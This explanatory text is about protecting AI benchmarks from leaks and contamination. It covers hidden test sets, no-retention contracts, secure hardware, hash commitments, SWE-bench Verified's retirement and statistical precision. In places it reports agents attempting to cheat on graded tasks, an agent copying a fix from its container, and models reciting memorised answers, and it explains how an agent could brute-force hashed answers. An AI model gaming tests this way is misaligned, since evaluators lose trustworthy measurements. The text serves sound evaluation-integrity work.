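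The Meta-Agent Challenge shows how the two defences can work together. Its auditing agent flagged five of the 117 runs for attempts to cheat. The second container and the password had stopped these attempts from raising any test scores, so Lu and colleagues kept the scores and reported the attempts. The auditor had agreed with a human reviewer on all eight runs used to check it. Seven of those runs were violations and only one was clean, so the check provides very little evidence about how often the auditor would wrongly flag a clean run.

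An audit is most useful where separation cannot help, as with the downloaded customer records, and for finding leaks the organiser overlooked. But a clean result applies only to the runs audited. The agent on AutoLab's record-matching task ignored the expected results in the readable folder, but a later agent may open them. The organiser should move the file even though no agent has used it, and audit again whenever the agents, the tasks or the grader change.

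## Keeping the questions from the model's developer

When an organiser sends all the questions to the developer's servers, the company's staff or models could work out the answers, even if the organiser moves the answer file, blocks every known copy on the web and grades in a separate container. Using models to do this has become cheap. In October 2026 the First Proof Foundation, a non-profit founded by mathematicians, gave AI systems ten research problems whose solutions nobody had published. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system solved nine for $1,888, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36.

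The organiser can only choose who controls the computer on which the model processes the questions. Entrants can submit their software to run on the organiser's computer, or the organiser can send the questions to a model running on someone else's.

### Sending the software to the questions

NIST tests face recognition software in the first way. A developer sends NIST a compiled program, and NIST runs it on its own computers, using photographs that the developer never receives. The program compares two photographs and returns a score for how similar the faces are. Because NIST does not ask for the source code, the developer can keep its methods fairly private too.

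Kaggle's offline code competitions work similarly. Entrants upload their code and any model files it needs, and Kaggle runs everything on the hidden questions without internet access. The K Prize, a contest in repairing software, also used this format. The format prevents the hand labelling that Optiver had to ban by rule, because no one on the team sees the questions.

A program that has read the questions can still leak a little information through its score. On the shipping-register test, a developer could write a program that answers normally if the first question mentions coal and submits nothing otherwise. A score of zero would then mean that the first question doesn't mention coal. Each submission reveals very little this way, so an ordinary submission limit is a good defence.

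AI companies are reluctant to send their best models anywhere, because anyone who copies a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers it learned in training, has the model. The largest models also need far more computing power than Kaggle provides. A commercial agent may also depend on its developer's own search engine and tools. If the organiser switches off the network, it tests a different product from the one people use, but if it leaves the network on, the agent's searches send parts of the questions to outside companies.

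How much an organiser loses by insisting on offline models depends on the task. On 4 December 2026 ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private version of its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The winner scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and all the winning programs can run offline. The loss is greater in research mathematics. One of the five systems in First Proof's October test used Kimi K3, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. The team could use it without sending the questions to its developer, Moonshot AI, but every solution the team submitted contained major errors.

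### ARC Prize's three sets

ARC-AGI-2 tasks show a few small grids of coloured squares before and after some change, and the entrant must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation divides the tasks by who may see them. Anyone can download the *public* tasks. The foundation sends the *semi-private* tasks to commercial companies' models, and it lets only a few trusted people see the *private* tasks. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the semi-private and private sets have 120 tasks each.

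The Kaggle contest uses both hidden sets. Under the rules in ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize 2025*, entrants saw live scores on the semi-private tasks, and the foundation scored the private tasks once, after the contest closed. According to ARC Prize, entrants in 2026 also had to publish their code before receiving official private scores.

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* sets out the rules for commercial models. Every company must agree not to retain the tasks, and a company that offers its model as a commercial service must earn more than $10 million a month from it. The foundation doesn't let models search the web, because a search could put semi-private tasks on the web. It calls the set semi-private because it admits that some tasks may leak anyway.

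The foundation compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks to detect leaks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so models may do better on those, and a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. But this check is not very sensitive. Suppose each set is a random sample of 120 tasks and a model's true success rate is 50%. The difference between its two scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. If one semi-private task in ten had leaked, the model's semi-private score would rise by only about 5 points.

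The foundation also uses the comparison when it verifies programs from the public. On ARC-AGI-2 it accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results differ by no more than 3 points. If the two sets were random samples of tasks, an uncontaminated program with a 50% success rate would fail that test nearly two times in three. The foundation has matched the difficulty of the two sets closely, so the failure rate should be lower, but 3 points is a narrow margin for 120 tasks.

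Comparing the semi-private and private tasks would be more informative, since no AI company has received the private ones. The foundation can do this for programs that run offline, but not for the commercial models, whose developers received the semi-private tasks.

Keeping the tasks secret does not hide their type. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, became public. The company could have trained the model on similar puzzles without seeing the hidden ones. On another person's private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 only tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. That suggests a narrower improvement, though it doesn't show how Anthropic achieved it.

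### No-retention contracts

Under a no-retention contract, the company agrees not to store the questions or the model's answers after the model has replied. Organisers can lose this protection when a company changes its terms. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs from its most capable models for at least 30 days, to detect misuse visible only across many requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that as a result ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 and some other evaluators withheld their prompts.

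Anthropic's stated reason for keeping questions for 30 days was safety, and keeping a question is not the same as training on it. ARC Prize's refusal still made sense, because an organiser cannot make a leaked question secret again.

Business customers objected too. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes how Anthropic began to relax its data retention requirement in September. As of November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default but offers some customers a temporary no-retention option for "their own internal business applications". A public test may not qualify. Anthropic is also introducing a system that lets customers keep the monitoring records in cloud storage they control. In August, OpenAI announced a way to monitor for misuse without retaining prompts.

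These arrangements reduce the number of stored copies, but the model still reads the questions in plain form on a computer that the organiser does not control. The organiser cannot see whether the company deletes anything. A contract gives the company a legal reason to comply, but the organiser would probably learn of a breach only if someone inside the company reported it.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

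A developer can also get the questions by funding the test. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had funded it, but Epoch did not disclose this until December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and a record score on the test.

Epoch AI disclosed the terms of access in January 2025 in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see both the problems and the solutions, except for a holdout of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. OpenAI would receive those problems without their solutions. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known these details.

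Epoch also said, in reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said in a comment quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout.

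The holdout was in use by 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes OpenAI's access to the problems and reports the model's scores. FrontierMath's Tier 4 is a smaller group of especially hard problems.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems, excluding public examples | 290 | 48 |
| OpenAI has the problem and solution | 237 | 28 |
| OpenAI has only the problem | 53 | 0 |
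| OpenAI has neither | 0 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score where OpenAI has the solution | 52% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score on the rest | 42% | 55% |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, GPT-5.4 Pro should have done better on the problems whose solutions the company had. The model did so on Tiers 1–3, but on Tier 4 it did much better on those whose solutions OpenAI did not have. Neither difference is statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, had a similar result on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved were among the 20 that OpenAI did not have.

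These results are evidence against large-scale cheating, but they could easily miss a smaller advantage. The Tiers 1–3 holdout has only 53 problems, so the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point difference runs from about −4 to 25 points. OpenAI has also had the text of those problems all along, so its staff or its models could have solved them. The Tier 4 holdout is better protected, but Epoch ran GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 through OpenAI's web app, which put the 20 held-out problems on the company's servers.

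### Secure hardware and encrypted computation

Some technical methods let a model answer questions without its developer seeing the questions or the organiser seeing the weights. In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) built a system that offers two of these methods.

The cheaper one, *confidential computing*, uses a processor with a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A test could run as follows:

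1. Both sides inspect and approve the program that will run the test.
2. The processor loads the program into the protected area and calculates its *hash*, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. The processor signs the hash with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
4. Both sides check the signature and the hash. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the organiser sends the encrypted questions and answer key.
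5. The program decrypts everything inside the protected area, runs the model and releases only the score.

The signature proves that a genuine processor loaded the agreed program. Both sides must still trust the manufacturer, and they must have noticed any flaw in the program that could let data out. Researchers have extracted secret keys from such processors by attaching equipment to the computer's memory, so the machine should not be in the developer's own data centre. The signature also doesn't prove that the developer sent the same model that it sells. The organiser could check this roughly by giving both versions harmless questions and comparing the answers.

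Encrypted computation does not need a trusted processor. In one form, called *secret sharing*, the organiser splits every number in a question into random parts and sends them to different computers. For example, the organiser could split 5 into 12 and −7. Neither computer can tell from its own part what the number was. To multiply the number by 3, each computer multiplies its own part by 3. The results are 36 and −21, which add up to 15.

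That calculation is easy because both computers know the 3. A model's weights are also secret, so the computers hold the weights in parts too, and they have to exchange messages to multiply two secret numbers. A large model performs billions of multiplications for each word it writes. Rajore and colleagues describe the overhead as negligible for confidential computing and "tractable" for cryptography. An agent that works for hours produces far more text than a model answering a short question, so confidential computing seems more practical for agents.

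Secret sharing keeps the questions private only if the computers do not pool their parts. Its basic form also relies on the developer to follow the procedure and supply the right weights.

Neither method protects a question once an agent searches the web for it, because the search engine receives the query in readable form. The organiser would have to give the agent a document collection to search inside the protected system, or accept that some of the questions will leak. BrowseComp-Plus provides such a collection, but not inside a protected system. NIST's programme for unreleased datasets doesn't need the cryptography, but it requires both sides to trust NIST.

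### Whether outsiders can check a private test

Secrecy also prevents honest readers from examining the test. A critic could argue:

1. A score deserves trust only if somebody independent can check the questions, the answers and the grading.
2. Nobody can check them without seeing them.
3. A private test hides them from everyone except the organiser.
4. Readers therefore have only the organiser's word that the score is right.
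5. An organiser can make mistakes, or depend on money from a company that it tests.
6. Readers should therefore give scores from private tests little weight.

FrontierMath supports both parts of the fifth premise. OpenAI paid for the test, and on 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Outsiders had been able to see only a few public examples.

The third premise is the weak one, because an organiser can show a secret test to an outside auditor. Few organisers do so fully. A panel of three academics reviews ARC Prize's methods and policy but does not check every result. Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the commissioned problems with anyone, so OpenAI can veto any auditor of a test of its own models.

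An audit can be small if it only has to detect widespread errors. Suppose 126 of 300 problems (42%) contain errors. A random sample of ten would have a 99.6% chance of including at least one of them. If only 15 problems had errors, that chance would fall to 41%, and the auditor would need to sample about 45 problems to raise it to 92%. The auditor must also be able to recognise an error, which can take days in research mathematics.

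The organiser could publish the sample so that everyone can check it, though agents could then find those questions on the web. But readers would have to know that the organiser had not picked its best questions or corrected them beforehand. It can prove this by publishing hashes in advance, a technique called *commitment*. The institute with the shipping register would proceed as follows:

1. For each of the 100 questions, it writes a record containing the question, the answer and a long random string.
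2. It calculates the hash of each record and publishes all 100 hashes before the first test run.
3. After the test, an outsider draws ten question numbers at random.
4. The institute publishes those ten records in full.
5. Anyone can calculate the ten hashes and compare them with the published ones.

If the institute had changed an answer from "yes" to "no" after seeing the submissions, the hash of that record would no longer match. The other 90 questions stay secret, because nobody can feasibly work backwards from a hash to a record that contains a long random string.

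The random string is essential. Suppose the institute left it out and published only a hash of each answer, written as 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no." With SHA-256, a standard method, the hash of 1 always begins 6b86b273 and the hash of 0 always begins 5feceb66, so anyone could read off the answers. A single hash for the whole list of 100 answers would be safer but still risky. An agent that was sure of 80 answers could try all 1,048,576 combinations for the other 20 and find the one that matched, which would take a computer a few seconds.

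A commitment shows only that the institute did not change its records. The answers may have been wrong from the start, or somebody may have leaked them. An institute that finds a mistake after publishing the hashes should release the original record along with the correction.

### First Proof's encrypted answers

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) used a related technique in its first round. The team published ten questions from their own unpublished research and posted encrypted answers. They released the readable answers on 13 February 2026, about a week after the questions.

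An encrypted file can serve as a commitment, since its owner cannot easily claim later that it contained something else. But some encryption methods let the owner prepare two keys that decrypt the same file into different texts. Abouzaid and colleagues do not name their encryption method in the paper. They could have removed the doubt by adding a random string to the answers and publishing a hash of the result.

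It hardly matters here, because the answers are proofs. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing when somebody wrote it, so the organisers would have gained little by swapping one correct proof for another. The encrypted file mainly supported their claim to have already solved the problems. A commitment is much more useful for a test like the shipping register, where nobody can tell from a bare "yes" whether the institute changed the answer.

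The first round had more serious weaknesses. The organisers had tried about 20 candidate questions on models from Google and OpenAI while choosing the final ten. They had switched off the use of their data for training, but they knew that Google would keep it for three days and OpenAI for 30. Because entrants ran their own systems, the organisers also could not tell how much human help the systems had received. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences describes this as one reason the organisers decided to run the next tests themselves.

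*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the new procedure, in which entrants supplied programs and the organisers ran them on rented computers they controlled. But the programs called commercial models over the internet, so the questions still reached the AI companies. For the preliminary trials in April, the organisers used only models available without data retention. That excluded ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the systems they later tested.

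Timing protected the questions better than the contracts did. Each system had 24 hours to solve all ten problems, with no human input, so a developer had almost no chance to train a model on the questions before the answers were due. The April trials were riskier because a company that broke its promise would have had about a month to use what it had seen.

The organisers finished testing on 1 June and released everything on 10 June, including the questions, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the systems' logs. Outsiders could then check the whole test. First Proof accepts donations from Anthropic and OpenAI but discloses them, and anyone who suspects favouritism can read the same solutions the referees read.

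To be this open, the organisers have to give up all ten questions each round. The second round needed 30 expert referees, and Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician creates and solves only a few suitable questions a year.

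## How long a hidden test stays usable

First Proof's organisers use each question once. Most other organisers can't do that, so they reuse a hidden test until its questions or answers have spread so far that scores no longer measure what they did at first. The time this takes is the test's *lifetime*.

If a share r of the answers leaks every month, an agent whose honest score is p can gain about r(1 − p) a month. If people use the test to compare systems that differ by d, the lifetime is roughly

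T = d / (r(1 − p)).

Suppose two of the 100 shipping-register answers leak each month, an agent would score 70% without leaked answers, and readers care about differences of 3 points. Then T is 0.03 / (0.02 × 0.3), or five months.

A hidden test's lifetime also differs between entrants. An answer posted in March cannot help a model that finished training in January and has no web access, but a search agent can use it the same day. A leak can also help entrants without containing any answers. In a Kaggle contest on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data, with summary statistics and a graph, and used it to their advantage.

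That case comes from *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a strict rule that a test has leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it over a network to a model. The rule is attractive because only the developer could measure r. But it would have made FrontierMath unusable after its first run on a commercial model, and GPT-5.4 Pro's later scores there gave no clear sign that OpenAI's access to solutions had helped it. Sculley and colleagues want to replace fixed tests with contests that have new tasks and many simultaneous entrants. They are current and former staff of Kaggle, which runs such contests.

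### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench, released in 2023, agents fix bugs in 12 public software projects. The agents do not see the tests that their fixes must pass, but the original developers' fixes were on the web from the start. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these tasks that engineers had reviewed. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this set 18 months later and urged other AI developers to do the same.

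OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty grading as the first of two reasons. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. One check required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the task description. Another tested for three repairs when the description included only one.

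That makes about 82 flawed tasks. An agent that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the leading score.

The second reason is that models had memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The six-month rise of 6 points represents about the same number of tasks. In its written reasoning for one of the 31, GPT-5.2 recalled a setting from a later version of the software. The hidden checks required this setting, but the task didn't mention it.

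OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, over 15 turns. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix word for word. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the changed code, and GPT-5.2 produced a complete fix from a fragment of the description. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them, so a second model checked the worst cases for hints.

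These transcripts prove that the models had memorised some tasks, but they don't show how much this raised their scores. *BenchChecker* (2026) provides an outside estimate. Removing the tasks it identified as contaminated lowered the scores of the ten leading entries by up to 11.8%. If that is a relative fall, 80% would become about 71%. The removed tasks may also have been easier for other reasons, as with the leaked medical questions. However, all ten entries lost more than 20% on tasks rated at one to four hours of work, and less than 10% on shorter ones. Leaks would produce this pattern, because they help most where scores would otherwise be low.

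OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. When it questioned models about that benchmark, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model recited a complete repair. This is reassuring only about training data, because agents can also find answers during a run. Shao and colleagues found an agent that had copied a repair from its own container during a SWE-bench Pro run.

### Collecting the questions after the deadline

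Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, had tried to solve the training problem more than a year earlier. In December 2024 he announced the K Prize, which offered $1 million to the first open-source AI to exceed 90% on a new version of SWE-bench. He explained in *konwinski prize* (Konwinski, 2024) that entrants could train on SWE-bench's published tests, and that most models had learned from the same projects anyway. So his team would collect the test tasks after the deadline.

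The first round of the K Prize closed in March 2025 with 616 teams, according to *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025). Kaggle froze the submitted programs for three months while new bugs and fixes accumulated. Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* reports that the winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, solved 7.5% of the tasks and received $50,000. Konwinski had announced that work on the next phase was under way, but no results from a second round seem to be public.

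The best system on SWE-bench had scored 55% when the prize began, according to Semafor's *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems*. Leaked answers are not the only plausible cause of the difference. The K Prize admitted only open models and ran entries on Kaggle's hardware, so the strongest commercial systems did not take part. The new tasks may also have been harder. Running the winning program on the old SWE-bench tasks as well would give a fairer estimate of the leaks' effect.

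Freezing the programs kept the answers out of their training, but a program with web search could still have found them. The organisers needed finished repairs to grade the entries, so the repairs were already on the web by the time the programs ran. The design works only because Kaggle cut the network connection. The results also come late, since the programs were at least three months out of date when they were scored.

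### Adding new questions continuously

Other organisers keep adding questions and leave the models alone. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automatic process that turns recent repairs on the code-sharing site GitHub into test tasks. Its first test had 294 tasks from 169 projects, many more projects than SWE-bench drew on. LiveCodeBench does something similar with problems from programming contests. Its organisers keep adding problems and filter them by release date, so a user can restrict each model's score to problems released after the model's training data ended (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, *Multi-LCB*, 2026).

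With a date filter, one collection can serve models of different ages. A problem from June can't test a model trained in September, but it can test one trained in May. The filter relies on developers to state correctly when their training data ended, and it doesn't stop a model from finding answers through web search. LiveBench, a broader test built from recent news and papers, also withholds its newest questions, but Sculley and colleagues point out that its source material is public and could leak.

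A test can become less useful even if nobody leaks its questions, because new models know more facts. BrowseComp was meant to measure web search, but *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions without tools in at least one of four attempts. The same model scored only 8.0% when it could search a collection from which the researchers had removed the supporting documents. Apparently, it was using search to confirm answers it already suspected, and it abandoned them when it found no support.

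The researchers therefore wrote 335 new questions, each of which depends on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days. They drew on databases of films, games, sports results, earthquakes, software flaws and news events, and left out anything widely reported. Each question then had to pass two further checks:

1. Three people tried to answer it by searching the web. If any of them succeeded within 30 minutes, the researchers dropped it.
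2. Reviewers looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones. If they found substitutes for all of them, the researchers dropped the question.

Without search, all 11 models scored below 2%. With search, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's summary gives the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but its results table shows drops of 14 to 36 points, averaging 29.

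Memory probably accounts for much of the fall in scores, and some may come from copies of BrowseComp's answers that agents have found online. Harder questions probably don't explain it, since a separate group of people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones. The ranking changed less than the scores. The same three models took the top places on both tests, though DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place to sixth.

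The new questions are ageing too. They date from spring 2026, so a model trained this autumn could know many of the facts. The dataset is also on Hugging Face, where a search agent may find it. The organisers can easily test what a new model already knows by running it without search. A score well above 2% would show that the questions were in the model's training data, but this check would miss copies that an agent finds by searching.

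### Forecasting, forwards and backwards

An agent can search freely during a forecasting test because the answers don't exist yet. Topcoder hosted such a test for prediction programs, running 12 monthly contests from September 2020 in which entrants submitted daily forecasts of river flow for the next ten days.

A question about a future event stays protected until the outcome becomes known or an insider publishes it. An agent can still copy the odds from a betting site, much as CASP entrants resubmitted the output of a public server, but the organiser could report how far each agent improves on those odds. The wait is a more serious drawback. Ten days is bearable, but most of the models tested on a question about next year's harvest will have been replaced before the answer is known. CASP's two-year rounds have the same problem.

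Backdated forecasting avoids the wait by using questions whose answers are already known. The organiser takes a question from, say, 2024 and asks the agent to forecast as if it were still 2024, using only pages from before that date. The test is blind only if nothing written later reaches the agent, because later text could reveal the answer.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show how easily later knowledge leaks into search results restricted by date. They searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became central to public debate only after the pandemic began. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which is relevant to that phrase only because of the 2021 riot at the US Capitol.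 The search engine ranks old pages by what people have since found important, so the ranking can give clues about later events even if the pages contain nothing written after the cut-off.

Other pages contain the later facts outright, because somebody updated them and the search engine kept the original date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 settled forecasting questions each. Leaks were pervasive with both and substantially improved a language model's forecasts. To backdate a test, an organiser needs an archive of pages saved at the time, with its own search program.

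Even a perfect archive leaves a problem that Paleka and colleagues call logical leakage. Suppose somebody collects settled questions in December 2026, and one of them is whether a certain bridge will collapse before 2035. If the bridge were still standing, the question would not be settled, so the answer must be "yes". An agent that knows how the organiser chose the questions can work this out without knowing anything about bridges. The organiser can prevent this by including only questions whose deadlines have passed.

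Backdating can work well for programs that calculate forecasts from supplied measurements. In one DrivenData contest with both a backdated and a live stage, the same three entrants took the top three places in each stage, though in a different order. Backdating is less reliable for language models because their training data may include the outcome.

### What 100 questions can show

Fresh questions are scarce. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) kept only olympiad problems newer than the training data of all three models it tested, which left 29 problems, a fifth of the set. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) notes that tests built from real bug fixes can grow only as fast as programmers produce suitable ones, and proposes generating artificial bugs instead. DeepSWE's organisers commission new tasks, 113 in total according to AI Engineer (2026), a conference.

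Small tests give imprecise scores. If an agent has a probability p of answering each of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

If an agent's true accuracy is 50%, the standard error of its score on a 100-question test is √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Its score would fall between about 40% and 60% in 95% of such tests.

A comparison between two agents is even less precise if they answer different questions. The standard error of the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, so the gap must reach about 14 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Two agents that score 50% and 60% in different rounds could therefore be equally able.

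If two agents answer the same 100 questions, only the questions that exactly one of them gets right affect the gap between their scores. Suppose there are 20 of these. If one agent gets 14 of them right and the other gets 6, the gap is 8 points, and two equally good agents would differ by at least that much about 12% of the time. With a split of 15 to 5, that chance drops to 4%.

A gap of 5 points on 100 shared questions can never pass this test. Even in the most favourable case, where the agents disagree on only five questions and the same agent wins all five, two equally good agents would produce a result that one-sided one time in 16. Such a set therefore cannot resolve the differences of 1 to 5 points that developers often advertise.

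The table gives approximate figures for other sizes at accuracies near 50%. The last column assumes that the agents disagree on a fifth of the questions.

| Test | Questions | Standard error | Gap needed, different questions | Gap needed, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent olympiad problems | 29 | 9.3 | 25.7 | 16.3 |
| Shipping register | 100 | 5.0 | 13.9 | 8.8 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 4.7 | 13.0 | 8.2 |
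| SWE-rebench | 294 | 2.9 | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| LiveBrowseComp | 335 | 2.7 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 3.9 |

Running each agent several times reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, but not in the choice of questions. The figures are also too optimistic when questions are related. A hundred forecasts about one election may all go wrong together, so they carry much less information than a hundred forecasts about separate events.

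### Comparing one round with the next

New questions are rarely exactly as hard as the old ones. Suppose agent A scores 70% on the first year's register test and agent B scores 66% on the next year's. If the institute also runs A on the new questions and A gets 62%, the second test was probably harder, and B is ahead by 4 points on the only questions both agents answered.

In the method of *rerun baselines*, the organiser runs the older agent on the new test rather than the newer agent on the old one. The older agent can take the new test fairly because the new answers are still secret, whereas the newer agent might find last year's answers on the web. The method also requires the older agent to remain available, and companies withdraw old models.

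Sometimes the two agents being compared were never tested in the same round. Suppose a third agent, C, beat A by 2 points in the first year and was not tested again, and B beat A by 4 points in a later round. This implies that B is 2 points better than C. If the agents disagree on a fifth of the questions, each comparison with A has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The combined error is 6.3 points, so the 2-point lead is very weak evidence that B is better. Every further round in such a chain adds error.

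The alternative is to keep some hidden questions from one round to the next. If agents do equally well on these *shared items* in both years, the organiser can attribute a change in scores on the other questions to a change in difficulty. But with 20 shared items, each agent's score on them has a standard error of about 11 points. The shared items are also the questions most likely to have leaked. If they have, new agents would do better on them than on the fresh questions, and the organiser would wrongly conclude that the fresh questions were hard and adjust the new agents' scores upwards.

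Changes in grading also prevent direct comparisons between old and new scores. In July 2026, Snorkel AI began using a panel of models to grade its programming test, Senior SWE-Bench, to make the scores less variable (Snorkel AI, 2026). On the new ranking, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 34.7%, and the next two models scored 30.5% and 29.5%. Comparing these scores with earlier ones would require regrading the old submissions.

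An organiser can at least prevent accidental comparisons between scores from different versions of a test. *RealVuln* (2026), a test of programs that look for security flaws, identifies each version by a hash of its answers, code and instructions, and reports every score with its version. Correcting even one answer changes the hash, and old results stay attached to the old version.

Organisers can also combine results from several rounds. If A and B both take four rounds of 100 new questions, the standard error of their average gap falls from about 4.5 points to 2.2. The test would then detect a difference of about 4.4 points, and each question would need to stay secret for only one round.
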